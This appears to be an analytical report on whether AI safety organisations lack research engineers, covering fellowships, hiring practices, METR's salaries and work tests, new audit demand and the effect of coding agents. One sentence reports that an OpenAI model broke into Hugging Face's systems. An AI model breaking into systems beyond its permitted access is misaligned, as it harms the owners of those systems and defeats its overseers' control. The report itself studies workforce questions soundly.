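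Zurek's review concluded that, in technical roles, AI safety had strong programmes for bringing in young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish fellowships in 2026. Research managers seemed especially hard to find, and the field might also need more security specialists. Zurek did not list research engineers as a separate shortage, but warned that the review's sources rarely define "research". If the word is read broadly, many of the missing senior researchers could be engineers.

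Other adverts fit the security finding. Apollo advertised security posts, and METR wanted an application-security engineer. METR explained in its advert, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, that its work depends on labs, governments and the public trusting it.

### How the claim changed from year to year

The claim was strongest in 2021, but it came mainly from one company. No employer in the table repeated it in 2022, though 80,000 Hours did. By 2023 Apollo said it could use more people of both kinds. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team gave the best technical reason yet for needing engineers, while a member of the same team expected managers to be the bottleneck. MATS's interviewees mostly wanted Iterators that year. By then the claim was weaker for the field as a whole, but it still had good support from teams scaling up a method they already knew would work.

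The wording changed in 2025, when Google DeepMind asked first for people and then for people who would implement things. According to Shah, that team's need for engineering had grown compared with previous years.

Elsewhere the emphasis moved to other roles, as in MATS's finding about senior researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (September 2025) summarised a survey of 38 people running organisations that work on AI risk. Respondents had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI, but research engineers were not on the list.

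The survey is weaker evidence against the engineer claim than it looks. 80,000 Hours didn't say how many of the 38 respondents ran technical teams, or how many gave each answer. A policy institute, for example, wouldn't list research engineers, since it doesn't hire them. The summary was also a newsletter for job hunters, and it encouragingly concluded that readers don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill.

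In 2026 no employer in the table said that a shortage of research engineers, by that name, was limiting its work. Apollo came closest when it called for more hands, and METR wanted the skills but did not use the title. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both made strong statements before and were still recruiting, which is stronger evidence of a change than if only one employer had stopped making the claim. Most likely, employers began to name an activity, getting known things built and run, instead of a job, and shifted some of their attention to security and research leadership.

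### New titles and new needs

Part of this change is only in job titles. Six of the seven adverts in the table from before 2026 had "engineer" or "engineering" in a title, compared with five of the ten from 2026. But in four of the other five from 2026, the employer still asked for software or engineering skill. The clearest case is OpenAI, which advertised in 2024 for research engineers and scientists to work on alignment, and in 2026 for a "Researcher" with strong engineering skills. Counting titles would show a fall in OpenAI's demand for engineers that does not appear in the work it described.

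Google DeepMind used inconsistent job titles in July 2026. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that the team thought of the job as "member of technical staff" and was not looking for one type of person. On 23 July the company advertised a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* role (Google DeepMind, 2026), which required three years' experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research.

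A change in an employer's needs is more convincing when the employer gives a reason unrelated to job titles. In the July post, Google DeepMind said it expected to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. It also required its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, while some other roles depended more on engineering than on research experience. METR's reason was the number of evaluations it wanted to run, and Apollo's was Watcher's growing number of users. At Google DeepMind and METR, the need moved towards engineering while the title "research engineer" became less prominent, and at Apollo it spread to product and security work.

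METR's hiring also shows why counting applications by title would be misleading. METR told earlier applicants that they did not need to apply again, so an engineer who applied in 2025 could be a candidate for "member of technical staff" a year later.

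## Whether pay and selection, more than a lack of able people, keep posts unfilled

By the summer of 2026 METR (2026) was offering salaries of up to $503,116, yet its head said it could not find enough people. Perhaps few people can do the work, in which case the field needs more training. Or perhaps plenty can, but employers pay too little, screen badly or distrust anyone they don't already know. In that case, employers could fill many of their posts by changing their pay and hiring.

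### How many able people the fellowships reject

Junior researchers mostly enter AI safety through fellowships, fixed-term programmes that usually provide a mentor and a project. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reported that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from Zurek's own unpublished research.

If programmes accepted exactly 3% of applications, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026 would have been chosen from about 75,000 applications. Far fewer people must have applied, because one person can apply to many programmes. If the average applicant tried five, there would be 15,000 applicants, and about 15% of them would get a place somewhere. So the acceptance rate makes the field look harder to enter than it is, but on these assumptions almost 13,000 people would still not get a place.

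How many of the rejected applicants could have done the work depends on how well the programmes choose. Zurek doubted that they choose well. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each. Similar programmes also look for different things, so a candidate rejected by one may suit another.

Zurek added that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance. This matters a lot when the acceptance rate is 3%. Suppose that applicants' ability follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.4 with their assessment scores, where 0 would make the scores useless and 1 would make them perfect. If a programme admits the top 3% by score, the average person it admits is better than about 82% of applicants, so the organisers will probably be pleased with their choices. But they will have admitted only about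 15% of the applicants who are in the top 3% by ability, or about 20% if the correlation is 0.5.

Redwood's first machine-learning course had a less extreme version of this problem in 2021, when it took 30 of about 500 applicants.

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejected applicants could do an engineer's job, though. Applying takes little effort, and many fellowships leave places empty, which is odd if they have more strong applicants than places. Zurek thought empty places in policy fellowships might mean too few applicants met the basic requirements. Organisers may instead be too cautious, and the numbers fit either explanation.

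It is also unclear how many fellows find jobs. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the 2026 fellows from every programme did so at the same rate, employers would have to hire 1,600 to 2,000 of them, or somewhat fewer if some people complete more than one fellowship. Zurek doubted that other programmes do much better than MATS and saw several reasons why they might do worse.

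### Hiring from a familiar circle

The weight that MATS's interviewees gave to recommendations works against able people whom nobody in the field knows.

Critics have accused Redwood, more directly than any other employer, of recruiting too narrowly. In 2023 they wrote that it hired almost exclusively from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that includes many of AI safety's funders. Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers, and the most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to having just finished a doctorate.

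The critics thought this had wasted money and time. Redwood's project to stop a model ever describing an injury fell well short of its goal. The critics called this unsurprising, because hundreds or thousands of researchers had failed to solve similar problems for almost a decade. They urged Redwood to write more for the wider machine-learning field, partly to attract experienced people from it.

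The criticism is mainly about senior researchers, so it applies less to engineers. The critics also credited Redwood with bringing in outside advisers on its later projects. But Redwood's history is some evidence against relying on familiar people. Its research team shrank from a peak of 15, including people on trial, to 10. The critics attributed much of this to changes of research direction, which choosing better junior staff would not have prevented.

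METR is harder to classify. Beth Barnes, its founder and head, said that only two or three of its staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. A critic replied that about half the staff had been around the field for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. Barnes answered that many of those people had not held a full-time technical safety job before METR. METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

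Both accounts can be true. METR does hire people without a career in safety research, but many of them had already taken part in summer fellowships, student groups or grantmaking. An excellent engineer at a bank who has done none of these may not know anyone who could recommend them.

### Why employers reject people who might be good

Employers reply that most applicants can't yet do the job. MATS's interviewees said applicants lacked independence, judgement about experiments and the ability to work in large codebases. METR wanted engineers for its evaluation team who could dig into an unfamiliar system, debug it from its logs and remove whatever was slowing it down. It also required an engineer running its cloud services to have at least eight years of professional experience, which a fellowship can't provide.

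Employers also want people who share their concern about AI. According to Zurek, those hiring senior operations staff mostly find junior people who share that concern and senior people who don't, and other kinds of employer seem to face the same choice. Many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek's evidence was anecdotal and came from outside engineering, but it shows how an employer can receive many applications and still feel short of candidates.

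Rejecting people who might well be good can also be sensible, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision as well as a salary. Say that a good hire adds 1 unit of value in the first year and a bad one costs 3, because senior colleagues have to check the work, redo some of it and then manage the person's departure. If p is the probability that a candidate is good, hiring them pays off only when

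p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means that p must be above 75%.

Suppose that one in five of the strangers on a shortlist is good, and the employer sets a work test that 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others pass. Half of those who pass are good. This is well short of the 75% bar, so the employer rejects them all, even though half of them would have done well. Among candidates who also pass a second test of the same quality, 80% are good, provided the second test measures something different from the first. If a trusted colleague's word is as informative as two tests, a candidate the colleague recommends can clear the bar without taking either.

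With more supervision, a bad hire would do less damage. If the damage fell from 3 units to half a unit, p would only need to exceed a third, and one test would be enough. An organisation with more supervision can therefore sensibly hire a candidate whom another was right to reject.

This reasoning justifies employers' choices only if references are that informative. AI safety employers don't seem to have published any comparison of how well recommended hires and strangers perform.

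### METR's hiring stages

METR relies less on reputation than the employers MATS described. In March 2026 METR told applicants that it judged them "primarily through work tests". On its *Careers* page, METR lists a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a paid in-person trial of realistic work that typically lasts about two days. Not every candidate goes through every stage.

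A code screen is usually a short programming exercise. It is easy to give to hundreds of strangers, and it removes people who can't write working code. Employers learn little from it about the people who pass, since even the RE-Bench experts' scores barely changed in the first two hours.

Take-home tests can be closer to the real job, because candidates have to read unfamiliar material and decide how to organise their work. METR said in a January 2023 notice that its first tests took from under 45 minutes to three hours, and that it paid for any expected to take more than an hour. Candidates who work alone can't show how they respond to a colleague's objections, and the employer can't tell how much help they had. A three-hour test may also end soon after the useful part begins.

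Technical interviews are better for finding out whether someone notices mistakes. An interviewer can show a candidate a plausible result and ask what could be wrong with it, or ask why they made a particular choice in the take-home test. But some people reason well alone and badly in front of a stranger, and interviews also favour candidates who have practised for them.

Behavioural interviews cover topics such as past disagreements and failed projects. They can expose someone who blames colleagues for everything, but the interviewer hears only one side. A reference would be most useful here, but candidates the employer doesn't know are the least likely to have one the employer trusts.

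The two-day trial gives the best evidence. It lasts about twice as long as a RE-Bench attempt, and the candidate works among future colleagues, who can see whether the candidate learns an unfamiliar system quickly and asks for help when stuck. But a silent bug may not be noticed for weeks, and according to MATS, even three months may not show whether someone can work independently.

METR used to want longer trials, and said in the 2023 notice that it would ideally hold one lasting one to four weeks. A month of work would reveal much more about a candidate than two days, but few people with full-time jobs, including engineers at frontier labs, could take part. A long trial therefore suits people who are between jobs or have just left university. The shorter trial gives METR less evidence about each candidate but lets more candidates reach the final stage.

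### METR's pay and the August 2026 interview

If a lack of money keeps posts unfilled, METR should have been able to fill them by paying more. It has tried this to some extent.

| Advertised | Post | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
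| June 2026 | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |
| Around September 2026 | Member of technical staff, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 |

The last row comes from *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that is hostile to METR but reports the advertised pay range. Between March and June 2026, METR raised the bottom of its range for general technical staff by 14% and the top by 12%.

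In August, Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, told Business Insider that the biggest bottleneck in AI safety research was people, not money. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives a detailed account of the interview. METR had been able to raise the funds it needed, but a shortage of people kept it at 35 staff when it would ideally be many times larger. METR's Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, and would have liked the whole field to be ten times bigger.

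Barnes's claim describes a bottleneck in the strict sense, and it is much stronger than anything in METR's adverts. Barnes was talking about people in general, but METR was mainly hiring for engineering skill at the time. The claim also deserves some extra trust because non-profits depend on donors, so their leaders have little reason to say publicly that money isn't the problem.

An economist would ask whether higher pay would fill the posts. In economics, a shortage usually means that at the current wage, employers want to hire more people than are willing to take the job. Employers then compete by raising pay, which leads some of them to make do with fewer staff and more people to apply or retrain, until the gap closes. A shortage that lasts needs an explanation, such as pay that can't rise far enough or skills that take years to learn.

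METR pays less than AI companies once shares are counted. Chris Painter, its president, told Business Insider that METR's salaries are similar to theirs but come without shares. METR's top salary roughly matched the $520,000 that Anthropic had offered interpretability engineers in 2024, before equity. Anthropic's shares could be worth more than the salary. In spring 2026 a prediction market put the chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027 at 84%, according to Zurek. Anthropic staff who expected a listing had good reason to stay until then.

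An engineer who earns $450,000 in salary and $500,000 a year in shares would lose more than half of their pay by moving to METR, even if METR matched the salary. METR would have to offer $950,000 to equal the engineer's total pay, and hardly any non-profit pays its staff that much. METR said it was open to paying "much higher" than its range to very experienced and exceptional researchers, but outsiders can't tell how often it has done so.

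Raising pay for new hires also costs more than their own salaries. Imagine an organisation with 35 staff on $400,000 each that could attract five more by offering $600,000. The five salaries would come to $3 million a year. Existing staff doing the same work would soon ask for the same pay, and matching it would add another $7 million, bringing the cost to $2 million per new hire. Such an employer could truthfully say that it had enough money for a much bigger team at its present salaries but couldn't find the people, even though higher pay would attract them.

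Higher pay might also only move people between employers. If METR hired five engineers from Anthropic's safety teams, it would fill its own posts but leave Anthropic with five vacancies. So far, most of the movement has been toward Anthropic. Barnes once listed 30 people who had joined Anthropic after years of technical safety work elsewhere, and guessed that about two of them didn't belong on the list.

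For the field as a whole, higher pay relieves a shortage only if it attracts people from outside. That takes time, even if a good software developer can learn enough machine learning in a few months, as Jones estimates. METR had offered higher salaries for a few months at most when Barnes spoke, so it is too early to conclude that they failed.

Painter also expected that more staff from AI companies would want to join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very fast. If so, the able people already exist and know about METR, but some of them stay where they are for reasons that a moderate pay rise wouldn't change. Perhaps they doubt that outside evaluation will have much influence until the law requires it. This doesn't quite contradict Barnes, who may have meant the people willing to join now, but it suggests that hiring is limited more by a lack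 of reasons to move than by a lack of skill.

### New demand for auditors

Regulation of that kind has begun. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of its models. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It will create some demand for people who can test models, but a company could comply with one modest contract.

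State laws may create more posts. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would add an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months to a yearly compliance audit. If it covered the same six companies, auditors would have to complete 18 risk evaluations and six audits a year. For comparison, METR spent three months of 2026 on one industry-wide risk assessment programme.

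Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, concluded that there are not enough people with the right skills for a system as demanding as the one in Massachusetts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think it insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations build up their staff. She presumably expects the number of qualified people to grow, though not quickly.

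New demand should push pay up, and auditors that charge AI companies could offer higher salaries than donors will fund. METR is badly placed to benefit, because it refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees, although it accepts free computing power from the companies. If audits become a paid service, commercial auditors could outbid METR for engineers, making its posts harder to fill just as its work became more important.

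### Evidence that would tell the two views apart

The most useful evidence is employers' own records of how many people reach each stage of hiring and why the rest drop out. If METR made 20 offers in a year and 15 were turned down for jobs at a lab, its problem would be pay or something else about the job. If it had 2,000 applicants and thought only three good enough for an offer, pay would matter much less, unless the best engineers had not applied because the job came without shares.

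Few offers could still mean either that few applicants were able or that the tests rejected able ones. An employer or a fellowship could find out which by tracking how the people it narrowly rejected do over the next two years. If they do as well as those it narrowly accepted, the cut-off was excluding people who could do the work. Fellowships with empty places could also fill some of them by lottery from the applicants they narrowly rejected.

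Testing for bias towards familiar people would be easier. Employers could have someone mark the work tests without seeing names or references, then compare the scores of strangers and recommended candidates. If strangers passed as often as recommended candidates but received fewer offers, familiarity would be deciding who was hired. A lower pass rate among strangers would support the employers' account.

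METR could also compare how many people passed its work tests before and after it raised its pay in 2026. But publicity may also have drawn some applicants, because in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and invited METR to help investigate. Painter's prediction would be better tested if a state's audit law took effect while METR's salaries stayed the same. If lab engineers then began to join METR, it would be hard to argue that there had been too few able people.

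## How AI coding agents change the need for engineers

METR's staff had been using AI to program for months when Barnes said in August 2026 that the organization could not find enough people. METR (2026) reported in February that seven of its technical staff had produced 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and respond to the results, sometimes for hours without help. Research engineers do many of the same things, so agents should change how many engineers a safety team needs, or what kind.

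### Two predictions

One view is that agents will end the shortage. Jones argued in 2021 that safety experiments needed serious software and that few people in the field could write it. If an agent can write it, a researcher who can describe an experiment clearly can run it without waiting for an engineer. The hypothetical team needed three engineers to run the 6 experiments a quarter that its seniors could supervise. If agents let each engineer run 6, the team needs only one, and the other two add nothing unless they can take on supervision. The team is then limited by its judgement about which experiments to run and which results to believe. MATS's interviewees reasoned similarly when they expected Connectors to become more valuable. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI would greatly change engineering at AI companies well before it reached human level, so the shortage could end before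 AI can do an engineer's whole job.

The opposite view is that agents make strong engineers more valuable and weak ones a liability, because an engineer who directs ten agents spreads both good decisions and mistakes across all ten. Suppose an agent can set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days. An engineer who writes down the expected starting loss will still catch a wrongly loaded model within minutes, and will complete many more sound experiments. One who doesn't will produce wrong results just as fast, and colleagues will have to work out which results are wrong.

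The cost of agents is another reason to care who directs them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the top salary METR advertised for general technical staff in June. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably much lower, but a non-profit that pays list prices could easily spend more on an engineer's agents than on the engineer.

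### What happens when part of the job speeds up

How much agents speed up an engineer's work overall depends heavily on the tasks they don't speed up. For example, a hypothetical engineer spends 50% of the week writing code, 35% debugging and monitoring runs, and 15% deciding what to run and what the results mean. If agents made only the coding five times faster, the same work would take 60% of the time, so the engineer would be about 1.7 times as fast overall.

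| What agents speed up | Time left | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1 |
| Writing code, five times | 10% + 35% + 15% = 60% | 1.67 |
| Writing code, debugging and monitoring, five times | 10% + 7% + 15% = 32% | 3.1 |
| Writing code, debugging and monitoring, without limit | 15% | 6.7 |

If an engineer spends 15% of their time making decisions and the rest coding and debugging, agents that speed up only the coding and debugging can make the engineer at most 6.7 times as fast. Once coding and debugging are both five times faster, decisions take up 47% of the engineer's time.

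This changes which engineers are worth hiring. An engineer who made these decisions in half the time would have been about 8% faster overall before agents, and is 31% faster with them. Both predictions are partly right in this example, because judgement becomes the limit and engineers who have it become more valuable. An engineer whose advantage was writing good code quickly loses most of that advantage.

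The example assumes that agents speed up debugging as much as coding. This is its most doubtful assumption, because someone has to check the agents' code.

### How much faster engineers have become

Anthropic and Google both report that AI writes most of their new code. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, and each engineer's quarterly output had risen eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Developers review that code before Google uses it.

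These figures overstate the gain in useful work, and a July 2026 note from METR gives several possible reasons. AI might use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. Researchers might enjoy directing agents and so produce code that doesn't help their research. Agents might also speed people up, perhaps more than 20 times, on minor code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. An engineer who writes 20 times as much code is no more useful than before if that code is worth 5% as much.

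People's own estimates of how much faster they work are smaller. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents thought they had produced 1.3 times as much value with AI tools in March 2025 and expected to produce 2.5 times as much by March 2027. METR had some doubts about the size of these estimates, partly because its own staff gave lower ones than other respondents.

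Self-reported gains from inside the labs are higher and harder to interpret. Anthropic published a staff survey suggesting that its model Mythos had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned this and asked for a third party to survey staff and managers instead, and for Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates and state precisely what they were estimating. METR had already criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

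METR used the January transcripts to try to measure time savings without relying on anyone's opinion of their own speed. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated saving ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times across the seven people. These figures cover only tasks for which someone used the agent, and people tend to use agents for the tasks that suit them, so the seven did not get through their whole jobs that much faster. The range is still wide for people who worked for the same employer in the same month. Part of it may reflect how well each person used the agent, which would support the view that agents widen the gap between engineers, but seven people doing different work can't establish that.

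### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also let them see its forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work.

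METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

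Including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. Adding models that Anthropic had used internally but not released raised the Anthropic-only estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

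METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

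METR's assessment is about progress in AI capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. The estimate therefore can't show how much faster the company's safety research is going.

Even for capabilities, "twice as fast" is not the same as "each engineer does twice as much". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the difference might be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. The argument has three steps:

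1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. The growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods must account for all the extra progress. If compute and methods had contributed equally in the past, methods would now have to be improving three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
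2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, doubling or tripling output then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

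That is close to the roughly 12-fold figure that Anthropic staff reported informally. It is much higher than a guess in METR's July note that overall research would double in speed when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The two estimates define research progress differently and make different assumptions about compute, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is more accurate.

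Cotra's formula also gives a way to compare the two predictions about engineers by how much an extra hire would add. Suppose agents raise a lab's total labour tenfold while its experiment compute stays the same. If they do this by making every person ten times as productive, a new engineer gets the same boost and adds about 3.2 times (√10) as much as before agents. If the agents instead do nine-tenths of the work themselves, a new engineer adds one person's work to a pool ten times as large, and contributes about a third as much as before.

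METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is nearer the first case. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Cotra compared the effect to giving everyone at the company ten days for each day that passes outside, and thought that Anthropic probably could not have matched this speedup by hiring, however many people it added. A new engineer would therefore be worth more to the company than before, but perhaps far less than better agents.

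Computing power could still become the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the results ruled out the strongest version of this worry, because extra labour had roughly doubled the speed of research without experiments running short of compute, but still found it plausible that compute would hold progress back later. If it does, faster engineers will spend more of their time waiting for processors, and choosing the most informative experiments will matter more than being able to set up many of them.

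### Which parts of the job agents can do

OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging individual skills, because they separate kinds of task. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has a reason to report progress but much less reason to publicise a 75% failure rate.

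Agents have changed **experiment speed** more than any other skill. An experiment on a language model often consists of small, well-defined jobs, such as writing prompts, collecting answers and plotting scores, and agents can do many of these. The share of time saved is smaller than the 46% success rate, though, because somebody has to check which tasks the agent did correctly. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If agents complete 46, the engineer spends 162 hours doing the other 54 by hand and, at half an hour each, 50 hours checking all 100 attempts. That makes 212 hours, so the engineer works about 1.4 times as fast. An engineer who needs two hours to check each attempt spends 362 hours and would have been quicker without the agents. Many failed attempts are obvious at a glance, which would lower both totals, but the engineer who can quickly tell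 good work from bad still gains far more.

Some errors are easier to see than others. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for visible ones, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the loss. Errors in Claude's API are also visible. According to PulseAugur's summary of Anthropic's figures, a model fixed more than 800 of them and cut the error rate by a factor of 1,000. The API reports its own errors, so an agent can tell when it has fixed one.

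Silent bugs are harder for agents to find. One agent found the transposed matrices at Amazon, but it worked under a human reviewer. The 79% success rate at monitoring is little evidence about bugs that monitoring would not reveal.

AI agents have the most mixed results on work that requires command of a large codebase. PulseAugur describes an AI moving a 50-million-line codebase to a new system in a single day, and Google reported that agents and developers had finished one complex migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. But a migration has a clear goal, since the software should do what it did before, and tests can check that it does.

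Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind argued in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026) that AI had made generating code comparatively easy, while software architecture, understanding large codebases and planning remained difficult. OpenAI's 25% figure for code that serves models fits this, since that code has to be fast, correct and compatible with everything around it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Both can be true because an engineer can steer an agent without writing any code. Both findings also fit Shah's statement that the hardest role to fill on Google DeepMind's safety team was someone to get changes into Gemini without damaging anything else.

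Agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether the result is any good. METR tested this when it revised its "time horizon", which measures the length of task an AI can just about complete by how long the task takes a person. On the original version, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

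One likely cause is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to appear, and both are true of choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

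The result on evaluations applies directly to safety work because designing evaluations is a large part of what METR and Apollo Research do. METR's staff were therefore judging models at a version of their own job. The parts of a strong engineer's work that agents replace least are choosing informative tests and noticing when a plausible result is wrong, followed by design work in a large, unusual codebase. Agents are a greater threat to engineers who need someone else to choose their experiments than to Iterators.

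These results are changing quickly. OpenAI's completion rate doubled in seven months, and an agent that fails three-quarters of the time at serving code in late 2026 may fail less often by late 2027. The weakness in judgement could last longer because it is harder to train away, but that is a guess, and companies are working hard to improve their training methods.

### What safety teams have done so far

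No AI safety employer appears to have said publicly that it is hiring fewer engineers because of agents. Several have kept recruiting while their staff used agents heavily. Anthropic was advertising for alignment research engineers and scientists in June 2026, a month after AI's share of its merged code passed 80%. METR raised its pay that month, and in August Barnes still wanted it to be many times larger, even though some of its staff were already saving large amounts of time with agents by January.

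That is evidence against the simple view that each agent makes an engineer unnecessary. It doesn't show that agents have had no effect, because an organisation with far more work than staff would keep hiring even if each person did three times as much. METR wanted to run many more evaluations, and there is reason to run more experiments when each one takes less work.

Employers' requirements don't yet show a clear move towards judgement either. In mid-2026, METR asked for engineering first and research taste second when hiring for its evaluation team, and Google DeepMind still required its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. If agents had already made coding plentiful, one would expect adverts to put research taste first. Employers may be slow to rewrite their adverts, or they may have found that people who can't engineer are poor at supervising coding agents.

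Junior engineers may be affected first. Agents now finish nearly half of well-defined two-to-four-hour tasks, the kind a supervisor would give a new engineer, and they don't need a weekly meeting. Where supervision is scarce, a senior researcher may reasonably prefer the agent. But juniors have always learned by doing those tasks, and Perez thought it took 6 to 18 months of practice to become good at empirical research. Agents could shorten that time by letting beginners run many more experiments, provided the beginners read the results closely enough to learn from them. If employers stop hiring beginners before anyone knows whether this works, in a few years the field will have fewer people who can supervise either juniors or agents.
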